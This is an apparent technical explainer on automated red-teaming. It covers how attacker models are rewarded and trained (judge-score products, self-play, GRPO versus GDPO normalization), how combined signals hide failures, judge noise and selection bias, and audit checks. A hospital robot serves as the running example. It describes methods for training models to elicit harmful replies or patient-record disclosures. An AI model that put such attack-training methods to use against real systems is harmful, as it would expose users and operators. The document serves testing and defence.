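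An attacker model could write what patients and visitors say to the hospital robot. The model could earn one reward when the robot's reply gets a grade above 2 and another when the robot discloses a patient's record.

### Which failures the reward pays for

Most designs combine scores for whether the target violated a requirement with scores for the quality of the prompt, such as whether it is readable or new. Prompt quality is not a safety requirement, since a clumsy question that extracts a patient's record still exposes a fault in the target. But quality scores discourage gibberish and repetition, and they give the attacker some feedback while violations are still rare.

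Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, multiply a judge's grades. The judge rates the target's response from 0 to 10 for how well it fulfils the assigned harmful objective (a), how harmful its content is (c) and how detailed it is (d). The attack reward is

a × (c + d) / 200.

A second reward has the same form but grades only the prompt. It multiplies the grade for faithfulness to the objective by the sum of the grades for coherence and for following the assigned strategy. The attack reward has a weight of 1, and the prompt reward has a weight of 0.5.

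Because of the multiplication, a response unrelated to the objective earns no attack reward, however harmful it is. If the objective is to extract a record and the robot threatens the patient instead, a is 0 and so is the reward. A response that fully fits the objective earns 0.5 if it is detailed but harmless, with grades of 10, 0 and 10, and also if it is fully harmful but has no detail.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and its reward is the sum of four terms, each positive or negative. One term depends on whether the defender's response was harmful, and another on whether the defender wrongly answered a harmful request or wrongly refused a harmless one. The other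 two depend on whether the attacker's output has the right format and keeps the intent of the original request. The table assumes that each term is worth one point and that the attacker earns the points for format and intent.

| Request | Response | Harm term | Refusal term | Output terms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| harmful | harmful answer | +1 | +1 | +2 | 4 |
| harmful | harmless answer | −1 | +1 | +2 | 2 |
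| harmful | refusal | −1 | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| harmless | harmful answer | +1 | −1 | +2 | 2 |
| harmless | refusal | −1 | +1 | +2 | 2 |
| harmless | harmless answer | −1 | −1 | +2 | 0 |

With these values, the attacker earns 2 points when the robot threatens a patient who asked about lunch, the same as when the robot needlessly refuses to answer. A hospital would probably consider the threat much worse.

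Wei and colleagues' six threat scores all concern the target. Their search is evolutionary, but the weighted sum of the scores could also serve as a reward. With equal weights, the sum slightly favors six weak signs of a violation over one clear violation, since a prompt that scores 0.2 in every category gets 0.20, while one that scores 1 in a single category and 0 in the others gets 0.17. Prompt quality is handled by requiring a minimum diversity across the whole set of prompts, so good writing can't make up for a missing violation.

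*RedTopic* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) combines scores using harmonic means. The harmonic mean of x and y is 2xy/(x + y), which can never be more than twice the smaller number. The method first combines the toxicity of the response with the novelty of its topic, then combines the result with the response's similarity to an everyday text that the attacker started from. In the first step, a severe failure on a familiar topic (toxicity 0.9, novelty 0.1) scores 0.18, while a moderate failure on a newer topic (0.5 for both) scores 0.50. When Ding and colleagues left out the harmonic means, the diversity scores outweighed toxicity. When they put all six scores into a single harmonic mean, training drifted towards the easier rewards.

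Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) avoid a combined reward in *Jailbreak-Zero*. They measure coverage of harm categories, diversity of topics and resemblance to real users' prompts separately, and warn that improving one often worsens another. Only coverage measures failures of the target. To train the attacker, they sample five responses to each prompt and count how many are harmful. Within each category, they train the attacker to prefer the prompts with the highest counts over a sample of the rest. This uses only the order of prompts within a category, so nobody has to weight one category against another, such as insults against leaked records. To increase diversity, they remove near-duplicates from the training data.

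### Group-relative training

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a widely used way to turn rewards into training updates. It repeats four steps:

1. The attacker writes a group of prompts for the same objective, often between four and 16.
2. The target responds to each prompt, and the scorer gives each prompt a reward.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the prompt's advantage.
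4. The program adjusts the attacker so that prompts with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to their size.

The advantage is a z-score computed within the group, so a prompt's score depends on the few others that the attacker wrote alongside it.

When there are several rewards, the usual practice is to add them and then normalize the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO* that this loses information. Suppose the attacker writes two prompts for the robot and can earn one point for a rude reply and one for a disclosed record. If one prompt earns nothing and the other earns 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second prompt earns 2 instead, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, but the advantages are still −0.71 and 0.71 because dividing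 by the standard deviation removes the difference between one failure and two.

Adding raw rewards also brings back the problem of units. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, point out that each reward's influence is then proportional to its standard deviation. If a judge grades rudeness from 0 to 100 and disclosure counts as 0 or 1, the attacker has almost no incentive to look for disclosures.

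### Normalizing before summing

Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), which Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA published in January 2026, reverses the order. It normalizes each reward within the group and then adds the results, with weights if the user wants them:

w₁ × (r₁ − mean of r₁) / SD of r₁ + w₂ × (r₂ − mean of r₂) / SD of r₂ + …

A final step normalizes these sums across the whole training batch, so updates don't grow with the number of rewards. The table leaves out that step and uses equal weights.

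| Total rewards of the two prompts | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| equal totals | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Under GDPO, a prompt that triggers both failures gets twice the advantage of one that triggers a single failure. This makes sense if the team wants joint failures, but less so if it wants to find any failure.

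Separate normalization breaks many ties, but not all. Suppose two of three samples earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. With equal weights, the two sets of normalized rewards cancel exactly, so all three samples get zero advantage. Liu and colleagues describe this case but state that GDPO gives the samples non-zero advantages. In *BalCapRL*, an image-captioning study, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove that summing rewards before normalizing always hides the difference between samples with equal totals, and that normalizing first generally doesn't.

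Liu and colleagues ran their experiments on tool use, mathematics and programming, not red-teaming. For tool use, they trained two small language models to call software correctly and in a required format. Averaged over five runs, the smaller model reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. It used the right format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. GDPO raised the larger model's accuracy by 1.7 points over GRPO and its format rate by 0.6. The researchers also tried a simpler fix, leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. This does distinguish totals of 1 and 2, but the smaller model trained this way never learned the format.

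In mathematics, three models had to solve competition problems correctly in at most 4,000 tokens (pieces of words). Across five benchmarks, GDPO exceeded the length limit less often than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and tied in one. The largest accuracy gap was on problems from AIME, an American competition, where the smallest model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. That model had scored 29.8% before training, so GDPO's advantage was that it shortened the answers with almost no loss of accuracy. In programming, with three rewards, the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO produced fewer overlong answers and fewer bugs on all four benchmarks.

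### When one reward is much easier to earn

In the mathematics experiments, writing short answers was much easier than writing correct ones. With either method, the smallest model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while its accuracy fell. Liu and colleagues tried to correct this in a larger model by giving the length reward less weight. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

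Making the easy reward conditional on the hard one worked better. The general rule is

easy reward = its usual value if the hard reward is at least t, and 0 otherwise.

In this experiment, an answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct. With GDPO, AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, and overlong answers rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. The length weight also began to work as intended, since each reduction now led to more overlong answers.

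*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training runs, reports that four variants of GDPO failed to beat a baseline with conditional rewards. It recommends giving secondary rewards only for correct answers. The evidence is thin, because one variant crashed or was unstable and another ran out of memory.

In red-teaming, writing a fluent prompt is usually easier than causing a violation. Under a conditional rule, a prompt for the robot would receive its fluency reward only if the robot violated a requirement. An attacker could then no longer score well with polite questions that get harmless answers.

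But an attacker trained with this reward earns nothing until the first violation. Bullwinkel and colleagues include an unconditional prompt reward to give the attacker feedback while successful attacks are still rare. A team could start with an unconditional reward and add the condition once violations are common enough to learn from.

The condition is a poor fit for two safety requirements. If the attacker were rewarded for rude replies only when the robot also disclosed a record, it would get no reward for provoking test D's grade 4 remark. A strict priority order has the same drawback.

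### Rare violations and rare judge errors

As with the disclosed record earlier, dividing by the standard deviation gives rare violations more weight than common ones. This matters more in red-teaming than in mathematics. Suppose a share p of the samples in a group violate a yes/no requirement. The rewards have a mean of p and a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so each violating sample gets an advantage of

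(1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p) / p),

and every other sample gets −√(p / (1 − p)). The table gives the values for groups of 16.

| Violations in 16 samples | Advantage of each violating sample | Advantage of each other sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 2 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

These figures use the population standard deviation, as Bullwinkel and colleagues do. The sample standard deviation, which Liu and colleagues use, gives 3.75 instead of 3.87.

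GRPO has this effect too when there is only one reward. GDPO applies it to every reward separately, which sets their relative weights. Suppose that eight of 16 prompts get a rude reply, one other gets a patient's record, and the remaining seven get neither. GRPO gives all nine successful prompts the same advantage, 0.88. Before the batch step, GDPO gives 2.87 to the prompt that got the record and 0.74 to each of the eight that got a rude reply. The disclosure counts almost four times as much as a rude reply only because it was rarer, regardless of which is worse.

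A red team may well want rare failures amplified, since it is most likely to miss them, but the same formula also amplifies the judge's rare errors. If a judge wrongly reports a violation of a requirement in 2% of harmless responses, about 28% of groups of 16 with no real violation will contain at least one false alarm. In those groups, false alarms are the only signal about that requirement, and if there is just one, it gets an advantage of 3.87.

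Graded scores don't prevent this, because normalization removes their size. The smallest non-zero attack reward in Bullwinkel and colleagues' formula is 0.005. If one response in a group of eight scores 0.005 and the rest score zero, its advantage is about 2.6, almost the same as if it had scored 1. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which GDPO gives a reward more weight on prompts where it varies little and no weight where it doesn't vary.

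The batch step can amplify rare signals further. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shows that with one reward, the step multiplies advantages by √(B/M) in the groups that contain any variation, where M is the number of those groups and B is the number of groups in the batch. If four of 64 groups contain one violation each, the factor is 4 and each violation's advantage rises from 3.87 to about 15.5. The effect is weaker when other rewards vary in most groups.

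If no sample violates a requirement, that requirement gives no signal. If each prompt has a 0.1% chance of extracting a record, 98.4% of groups of 16 prompts will contain no disclosure, and in those groups the other rewards, such as fluency, decide what the attacker learns. Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *LightningRL* when training models to be both fast and accurate. If every answer in a group was wrong, only speed counted, so they discarded groups without a correct answer. An attacker trained this way would no longer learn from fluency alone, but it would also train mostly on objectives where the target already fails.

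The second-to-last row of the table may help explain why trained attackers become repetitive. If 15 prompts succeed with a familiar approach and one with a new approach fails, the new one gets −3.87. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attackers settled on a narrow set of framings, and attribute this to group-relative training, which rewards whatever works reliably and doesn't encourage alternatives. Two methods for varying the attacker's word choice didn't solve the problem, and the researchers suggest adding a reward for new strategies.

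### Later tests and variants of GDPO

Evidence from red-teaming itself is limited. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender together and compared GDPO with a weighted sum. On WildJailbreak, a benchmark of adversarial prompts, the defender gave harmful responses 21.8% of the time with GDPO and 30.4% with the weighted sum. With three runs each and standard deviations of 5.4 and 14.9 points, this difference could easily be due to chance. The harmful-response rate also measures how safe the defender became, not how many kinds of failure the attacker found.

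RedTopic normalized its rewards separately before GDPO existed. Ding and colleagues report that with ordinary training, the attacker model exploited easy rewards early, such as the one for readable prompts, while with their version it kept exploring and improved the combined score. Their version also varied the weights during training, so the gain may not come from normalization alone.

The worst results for GDPO come from Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*. They trained a four-billion-parameter model to give correct and short answers to mathematics problems. Its average accuracy was 25.8% before training, 39.0% after training with summed rewards and 13.4% after training with GDPO. The GDPO model kept to the length limit 97.8% of the time, so it had apparently learned the easy reward, for length, at the expense of the hard one, for correctness. In tool use, however, GDPO was slightly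 more accurate than summed rewards with both models they tested.

Jiang and colleagues also tested a version that normalizes each reward separately but leaves out the batch step, and it reached 38.8%. This suggests that the batch step, rather than separate normalization alone, caused the poor mathematics result, at least in their implementation. However, Liu and colleagues had found that leaving out the batch step sometimes made training fail.

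Jiang and colleagues' method, DVAO, multiplies each normalized reward by its standard deviation, so that rewards with more variation count more, then divides the sum by the weighted total of the standard deviations. The multiplication undoes the earlier division, so DVAO is a rescaled version of summing the rewards first. In the two-prompt example, totals of 0 and 1 again give the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2. DVAO still reached 42.2% in mathematics, so the distinction that motivated GDPO may not have mattered much in that task. For the robot, DVAO would give a rare disclosure no more credit than a common rude reply, but the result would again depend on the units of the rewards.

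Bai and colleagues object that z-scores can put most of a group's advantage on a single sample. In a group of 16 samples with one violation, the violating sample accounts for half of the total absolute advantage. Their method replaces z-scores with a form of quantile normalization that compresses large gaps, and then removes correlations between the rewards.

Adding correlated rewards counts whatever they share more than once. If two judges both react to violent language, a violent response is rewarded twice for it. Conditional rewards make this worse, since they are zero whenever the main reward is too low. Suppose each reward is standardized across a group of 16 prompts, and only one prompt causes a violation. If that prompt also earns a conditional reward for fluency, it gets 3.87 from each reward.

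However, removing the correlation between two rewards can give the one with the smaller weight a negative weight. Olaleye and colleagues calculate that this happens when the correlation exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²), where a and b are the original weights and a is larger. With weights of 1 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.55. In one of their mathematics experiments, the correlation was about 0.98, and the reward for correct formatting fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training. With the weights of 1 and 0.5 that Bullwinkel and colleagues use, the threshold would be 0.80. If the reward with the smaller weight represented a safety requirement, a negative weight would train the attacker to avoid violating it.

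## Testing which failures a combined signal hides or favours

A red-teaming campaign usually produces a list of failures and a total count. A reader can't tell from these alone whether a requirement with no failures is hard to violate or the search barely tested it. Eight checks help distinguish these explanations. Some need only a good log of the campaign, and others need new runs.

Suppose a search has run 1,000 simulated rounds with the hospital robot, using the minimum of the rescaled margins as its signal, with these results:

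| Requirement | Rounds in which it had the lowest margin | Rounds that violated it | First violation | Lowest raw margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance | 930 | 212 | round 41 | −0.50 m |
| Motor | 62 | 0 | none | +11 °C |
| Speech | 8 | 3 | round 388 | −2 grades |
| Patient record | 0 | 0 | none | no graded margin |

The total of 215 violations looks impressive, but nearly all of them concern clearance.

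### Logging and counting

An auditor needs a log of every round's raw margins, inputs, robot replies, separate judge scores and rescaling constants. The constants matter if the program calculated them from the tests so far, because a new test may then have reversed the order of two old ones. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine how red teams compare attack success rates. They warn that researchers often can't repair a faulty comparison afterwards without very detailed logs. Reanalysing existing logs wasn't enough for their own paper, so they had to run new experiments.

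The auditor can use the log to count violations of each requirement. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* that an attacker trained on a general safety score may elicit only profanity, even if the scorer can detect many other harms. They therefore list the attacker's goals in advance and report a success rate for each.

The counts should also be reported with the search effort behind them. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one jailbreak method had 392 responses per prompt to choose from and the other had one. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response is 98% in 392 attempts and 18% in 20. A requirement that was not violated in 20 attempts may therefore be as easy to violate as one that was violated during a much longer search.

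How often each requirement determines the signal is a good measure of how much effort the search spends on it. If the signal is a minimum, the requirement with the lowest rescaled margin determines it. If the signal is a sum, every margin contributes, so the program should record how much each weighted margin changes between rounds, because a large margin that never changes raises the total but doesn't guide the search.

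The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) recommends a similar breakdown for indices that rank countries. In its example, Finland ranks first in an index of technological achievement with 74 points but scores only 19 for patents. For the robot, the breakdown shows that the patient record never guided the search, so the zero in that row is very weak evidence that the robot protects records.

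### Changing units and rescoring stored tests

To check whether the signal depends on the choice of units, the engineers can express one margin in another unit, convert its limit and rescaling constant to match, and rerun the search from the same random seed. Apart from rounding effects, the program should propose the same tests. If it doesn't, the signal probably compares values in raw units somewhere, or someone forgot to convert a constant. The choice of units can have a large effect, as the car experiment with rescaled speeds showed. This check can't detect a badly chosen range, because a bad range of 5 m is equally bad when written as 500 cm.

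Rescoring the stored tests with other ranges and combining functions can show how much those choices matter. The OECD handbook divides this work into uncertainty analysis, which measures how much the results vary when the choices vary, and sensitivity analysis, which measures how much each choice contributes to that variation. It suggests varying the set of indicators, the errors in the data, the treatment of missing values, the normalization, the weights and the aggregation method.

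Three passing tests from earlier are enough for a small version of this check. Their clearance and motor margins are 0.10 m and 30 °C for A, 1.00 m and 2 °C for B, and 0.01 m and 40 °C for N. The table ranks them starting with the one nearest to failure, using a motor range of 60 °C throughout.

| Clearance range | Minimum | Mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | N, B, A | B, A, N | N, B, A |
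| 5 m | N, A, B | B, A, N | N, B, A |

N comes first in four of the six rankings and last in the other two. This is due to the combining function, since switching from the minimum to the mean moves N from first to last with either range. The range matters less here because changing it only swaps A and B, and only under the minimum. In a full campaign, the engineers could take the 20 lowest-scoring rounds under each combination and count how many appear on every list, and how many requirements those rounds involve.

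Some change in ranks is normal even in a well-built index. The Joint Research Centre (2017) audited the CRI Index, which ranks countries, by varying its weights, its aggregation formula and its estimates of missing values. It judged the index reliable, although it found robust ranks for only one-third of the countries. Domínguez-Torreiro and Caperna warn that averages are especially sensitive to method when the indicators are weakly correlated. Requirements as different as clearance and privacy are likely to be weakly correlated.

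They also caution against the common habit of removing outliers before such an analysis. Their example is a dashboard for monitoring risk in the European financial system, where analysts need to see the extreme values. An unusually low margin in a red-teaming log may likewise be the failure that the red team is looking for.

Rescoring can't recover tests that the search never ran. The robot's motor never got hotter than 69 °C in the 1,000 rounds, so the log contains no overheated motor to find, whichever signal is used. The rankings might agree closely only because the search kept trying similar rounds. Agreement is reassuring only if the log contains low margins for every requirement.

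### Checks that need new runs

Dropping one requirement at a time is a direct test for masking. If the engineers remove clearance from the signal, rerun the search and find that the motor now overheats, the clearance margin was probably hiding the motor's margin. The program should still check clearance after each round, so that it doesn't miss any clearance violations.

Dropping a requirement may change nothing because its margin was never the lowest, because the system cannot violate it, or because another requirement measures nearly the same thing. To test for the last possibility, engineers have to drop both requirements together, because if they drop only one, the other takes its place.

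Engineers can plant failures to test whether the campaign could have found a violation. They can start by feeding the monitor a recorded example of each violation. If the monitor misses a reply that contains a patient's record, a search that relies on it can't detect that violation. The engineers can then plant faults in the robot, for example by weakening the simulated motor's cooling or adding a phrase that makes the robot reveal a fictitious record.

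The planted faults should vary in how hard they are to find. If the search finds all five clearance faults but only one of five motor faults, then finding no other motor faults is weak evidence that none exist. Finding every planted fault is less informative, because it only shows that the search can find faults like those.

The last check is a short search on each requirement alone. If 100 rounds aimed only at the motor make it overheat when 1,000 rounds with the combined signal didn't, the combined signal probably hid the failure. If neither search makes it overheat, the limit may be hard or impossible to break, or the score may be too flat to guide either search. A yes/no requirement, such as the one for the patient record, needs a graded measure for this check to be very informative.

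Searches involve chance, so a single comparison isn't enough. Suppose the combined signal finds a violation in five of ten runs and the separate search in eight of ten. If the two were equally good, a difference at least this large would still occur about a third of the time. Formica and colleagues used 50 searches per setting in their study of weights.

### Requirements that overlap

Suppose the hospital adds a fifth requirement, that the robot must brake within one second when someone steps in front of it. Late braking usually means that the robot gets too close, so this requirement and the one on distance largely measure the same thing. The OECD handbook calls this double counting. If two indicators are collinear and have weights w₁ and w₂, whatever they both measure gets a weight of w₁ + w₂. With equal weights, adding the braking rule raises the share of the total weight on near-collisions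 from 25% to 40%.

Adding an exact copy of the lowest margin doesn't change the minimum, but with k = 10 it can reduce the soft minimum by up to log(2)/10 = 0.069. Overlap also affects how a campaign divides its rounds, since five separate searches of equal length would devote two-fifths of them to near-collisions.

A combined signal can also inflate the results. If 212 rounds violate clearance, 205 violate the braking rule and 200 violate both, the counts add up to 417 violations in only 217 rounds. Noise inflates the results further. If two judges each raise false alarms on 5% of replies, independently, together they will wrongly flag nearly 10%.

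A high correlation doesn't prove that one requirement is redundant. In the handbook's example, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website had a correlation of 0.88, but they may reflect different aspects of how firms adopt technology. Similarly, the robot might brake late when the person has already moved away, which violates only the braking rule. It makes sense to keep both verdicts and let the two requirements share one weight. The engineers should also measure the correlation in random rounds, because the search's choice of tests can create or remove correlations.

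### Saturated scores and limits that cannot fail

A score is saturated when the underlying quantity can change without changing the score. For instance, a classifier that rounds its probability of harm to two decimals gives 0.00 to replies with probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.004, although the second reply is 40 times as likely to be harmful. Moving from the first reply to the second therefore doesn't raise the search's score. Saturation can also happen at the top of the scale. A judge whose scale stops at 5 gives the same grade to a crude threat and a far worse one, so the score can't guide a search towards the more severe failure.

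A saturated score adds only a constant to a sum, so it has no influence on the search, but in a minimum it can keep the other scores from having any influence. If the limit on the probability of harm is 0.02, the raw margin can never exceed 0.02, so the minimum can't either. Test A's rescaled clearance margin of 0.05 would then have no effect. A simple check for saturation is to count how many different values each score takes and how many readings lie at either end of its range.

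Some requirements have no violations because the condition that triggers them never occurs. Suppose the robot must return to its dock within two minutes whenever its battery falls below 10%. If the simulated rounds are too short to drain the battery, the robot meets this requirement every time without being tested on it. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) calls this vacuous satisfaction and proposes replacing the requirement with a new formula stating that the trigger never happens. A test that violates the new formula drains the battery below 10%, so the same search tools can look for such a test. If they find none, it is more accurate to report the requirement as untested than as having no violations.

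In other cases, the trigger occurs but the system can't break the limit. For example, a robot whose motor shuts off at 75 °C will never reach a limit of 80 °C. Including such a limit in the signal can keep drawing the search towards a failure that can't happen, as the engine limit did in the car experiment. If engineers run a search on that requirement alone, its margin will level off above zero. The margin can also level off at a local optimum, so they should restart the search from different tests and look for a physical explanation before removing the requirement from the signal.

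### How a search selects a judge's errors

Suppose every test has a true rescaled margin of 0.30 for both motor temperature and speech, so no test violates either constraint. The temperature sensor's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02. The judge that scores speech is much noisier, with a standard deviation of 0.30. Neither the sensor nor the judge is biased.

A search that keeps the lowest reading doesn't get a typical one. On average, the lowest of n readings lies e(n) standard deviations below the true value, where e(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives an exact formula, which in this case becomes

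e(n) = n ∫ x · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ · φ(x) dx,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. The value is 0.85 for three readings, 2.04 for 30 and 3.24 for 1,000. The expected lowest readings in 1,000 tests are therefore

- motor: 0.30 − 3.24 × 0.02 = 0.24
- speech: 0.30 − 3.24 × 0.30 = −0.67.

The minimum falsely indicates a serious speech failure. About 159 of the 1,000 speech readings fall below zero, and the 100 lowest combined scores will almost certainly all come from speech. A search that builds on its best tests would then concentrate on wording the judge happened to misgrade.

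Smith and Winkler (2006) describe the general problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Someone who picks the option with the best estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased.

The remedy is to retest the selected cases with fresh readings and discard the readings used to select them. The average of nine fresh readings has a standard deviation of 0.10, so it falls below zero only about 0.13% of the time. On average, about 0.2 of the 159 false failures would still average below zero. Keeping the old reading could leave a false failure in place, since −0.67 and two fresh readings of 0.30 have an average of −0.02.

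Retesting only the apparent failures takes about 1,400 extra judgements. Matching the sensor's precision on every speech score would take 225 judgements per round, or 225,000 in all.

The judge should regrade the stored reply, because a new round may produce a different one. If the robot threatened a patient, a polite answer the next time doesn't undo the violation. New rounds help estimate how often the failure occurs.

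Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction instead, which pulls each estimate towards values that were plausible beforehand. If true speech margins had a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.15 across tests, a reading of −0.67 would become an estimate of 0.11. The correction needs no new judgements, but it needs a believable distribution of true margins, which is hard to get from a search that keeps changing its tests. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares corrections for estimates of selected winners and finds that cross-fitting, which selects on one part of the data and estimates on another, does best when the options are similar. Fresh judgements also keep the data used for estimation separate from the data used for selection.

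Noise also hides real failures. A reply with a true margin of −0.10 gets a positive score from this judge 37% of the time. The engineers should therefore also regrade the replies that passed narrowly and a random sample of all passing replies.

### How noisy judges are in practice

In *The Coin Flip Judge*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to choose the better of two answers, 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for the same task. A majority vote needed 11 trials to match the 50-trial verdict 95% of the time. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero reduced the inconsistency but didn't eliminate it. These results probably overstate how inconsistent judges are on clear violations, because the models were older and the answers were deliberately close in quality.

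Other studies found more stable scores. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) repeated its safety scoring three times on the same outputs and found very little variation for most models. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 200 examples per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for its average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, depending on the metric.

But both studies looked at scores for whole sets of outputs, where individual errors largely cancel out. A search instead picks out the largest errors, so the top of a red-teaming list can contain many false failures even when the averages are stable.

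Noise also varies between requirements. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six models judge responses on six criteria, then translated the responses into five languages and checked whether the verdicts stayed the same. The judges were generally more consistent about violence than about advice in regulated fields such as finance. When judging the safety of responses about regulated fields, one judge gave matching verdicts 98.7% of the time, but its chance-corrected agreement was only 0.09, where 1 is perfect. It gave almost every response the same verdict, so matches were nearly guaranteed. Similarly, a judge that flags 1% of responses at random will agree with itself 98% of the time.

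### Errors that repetition does not remove

If a judge always mistakes a certain style of refusal for a harmful answer, asking it again won't correct the error. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 responses to attacks that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. People considered only 1,437 (22%) of them harmful. Four other judges performed close to chance on a balanced sample of these responses. They would probably do better on ordinary outputs, because the sample left out the easy cases that the original judge had not flagged, but a campaign's list of failures consists of flagged responses like these.

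A judge's false alarms can change which attack looks best. In one comparison, an attack that tries many random variations of each request had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for the judge's errors and the lowest afterwards. They recommend collecting several flagged responses for each harmful behaviour instead of stopping at the first. Adding judges is less reliable, because for some behaviours almost all the judges agreed and were wrong.

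Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect on a reported rate:

reported rate = true-positive rate × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate).

Suppose the robot is rude in 1% of rounds and gives bad medical advice in 1%, and the judge detects 90% of each kind of violation. If the judge also wrongly flags 0.5% of safe rounds for rudeness and 5% for bad medical advice, the reported rates are 1.4% and 5.9%. Bad advice looks about four times as common as rudeness, although the true rates are equal. About 65% of the rudeness flags are real, compared with 15% of the flags for bad advice.

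Solving the formula for the true rate corrects this only if the error rates were measured on the kind of replies the campaign produces. A judge may be wrong much less often on ordinary conversations than on the strange replies that attacks provoke. People should therefore label a sample of flagged and unflagged replies from the campaign itself, separately for each requirement. Confirming failures with a different judge from the one that guided the search also helps. Padmakumar and colleagues trained their attacker with one set of judges and measured its success with others.

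### Reading "no violation found"

If 1,000 randomly chosen rounds contain no violation, the true violation rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. This calculation doesn't apply to a guided search, because its rounds aren't a random sample.

Researchers disagree about how much such a search can establish, and have studied the question mainly for fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs to try to make it crash. *STADS* (2018) treats the discovery of new program behaviour like the discovery of new species, and estimates the probability that the next input will reveal something new. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that fuzzing provides little or no evidence about what remains undiscovered. Ecologists can estimate a fish population from how many fish they catch twice, but in fuzzing it is often unclear whether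 two crashes have the same cause, and the crashes aren't found independently.

The sceptical view seems safer for a combined signal. A search that ignores the motor will soon stop finding anything new about it, so a low estimate would mainly mean that continuing the same search is pointless. Planted faults and separate searches are better evidence because they test whether the campaign could have found a motor failure.

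| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One requirement sets the signal in nearly every round | masking, or a badly chosen range | drop it and rerun; search the others alone | reserve rounds for each requirement |
| The order of tests changes with the units | raw units in the formula, or an unconverted constant | convert all limits and constants, then rescore | rescale each margin before combining |
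| The top tests change with the combining function | compensation or masking | compare the raw margins of the top tests | keep top tests from several signals |
| Two requirements nearly always fail together | overlap | count joint and separate violations; drop both | share one weight, but keep both verdicts |
| Many tests have identical scores | saturation or a yes/no measure | compare the scores with the raw measurements | use a wider curve, log-odds or a graded measure |
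| No violations, and the trigger never occurs | vacuous satisfaction | search for the trigger | change the allowed inputs, or report "untested" |
| No violations, and the margin levels off above zero | an unbreakable limit or a local optimum | restart from different tests; look for a physical cause | remove an unbreakable limit from the signal, but keep checking it |
| Failures disappear when the judge regrades them | selected noise | obtain several fresh judgements of the stored reply | count only confirmed failures |
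| Failures persist, but people reject them | systematic judge error | have people label a sample for each requirement | replace the judge or correct the reported rate |

"No violation found" is hard to interpret without the details behind it. For each requirement, a report should disclose:

- the exact wording, limit and unit, and how the program measured the margin
- the rescaling constants, combining function, and any weights or priorities, including changes during the campaign
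- the allowed inputs, the number of rounds and the rule for stopping
- how many rounds the requirement guided, and how often its trigger occurred
- the lowest raw margin reached, and the numbers of flagged and confirmed violations
- the judge's version and instructions, the number of repeated judgements, and its error rates on outputs from the campaign
- how many planted failures the search found, and how many it missed
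- the length and result of any search on that requirement alone
- whether other people can obtain the full log.
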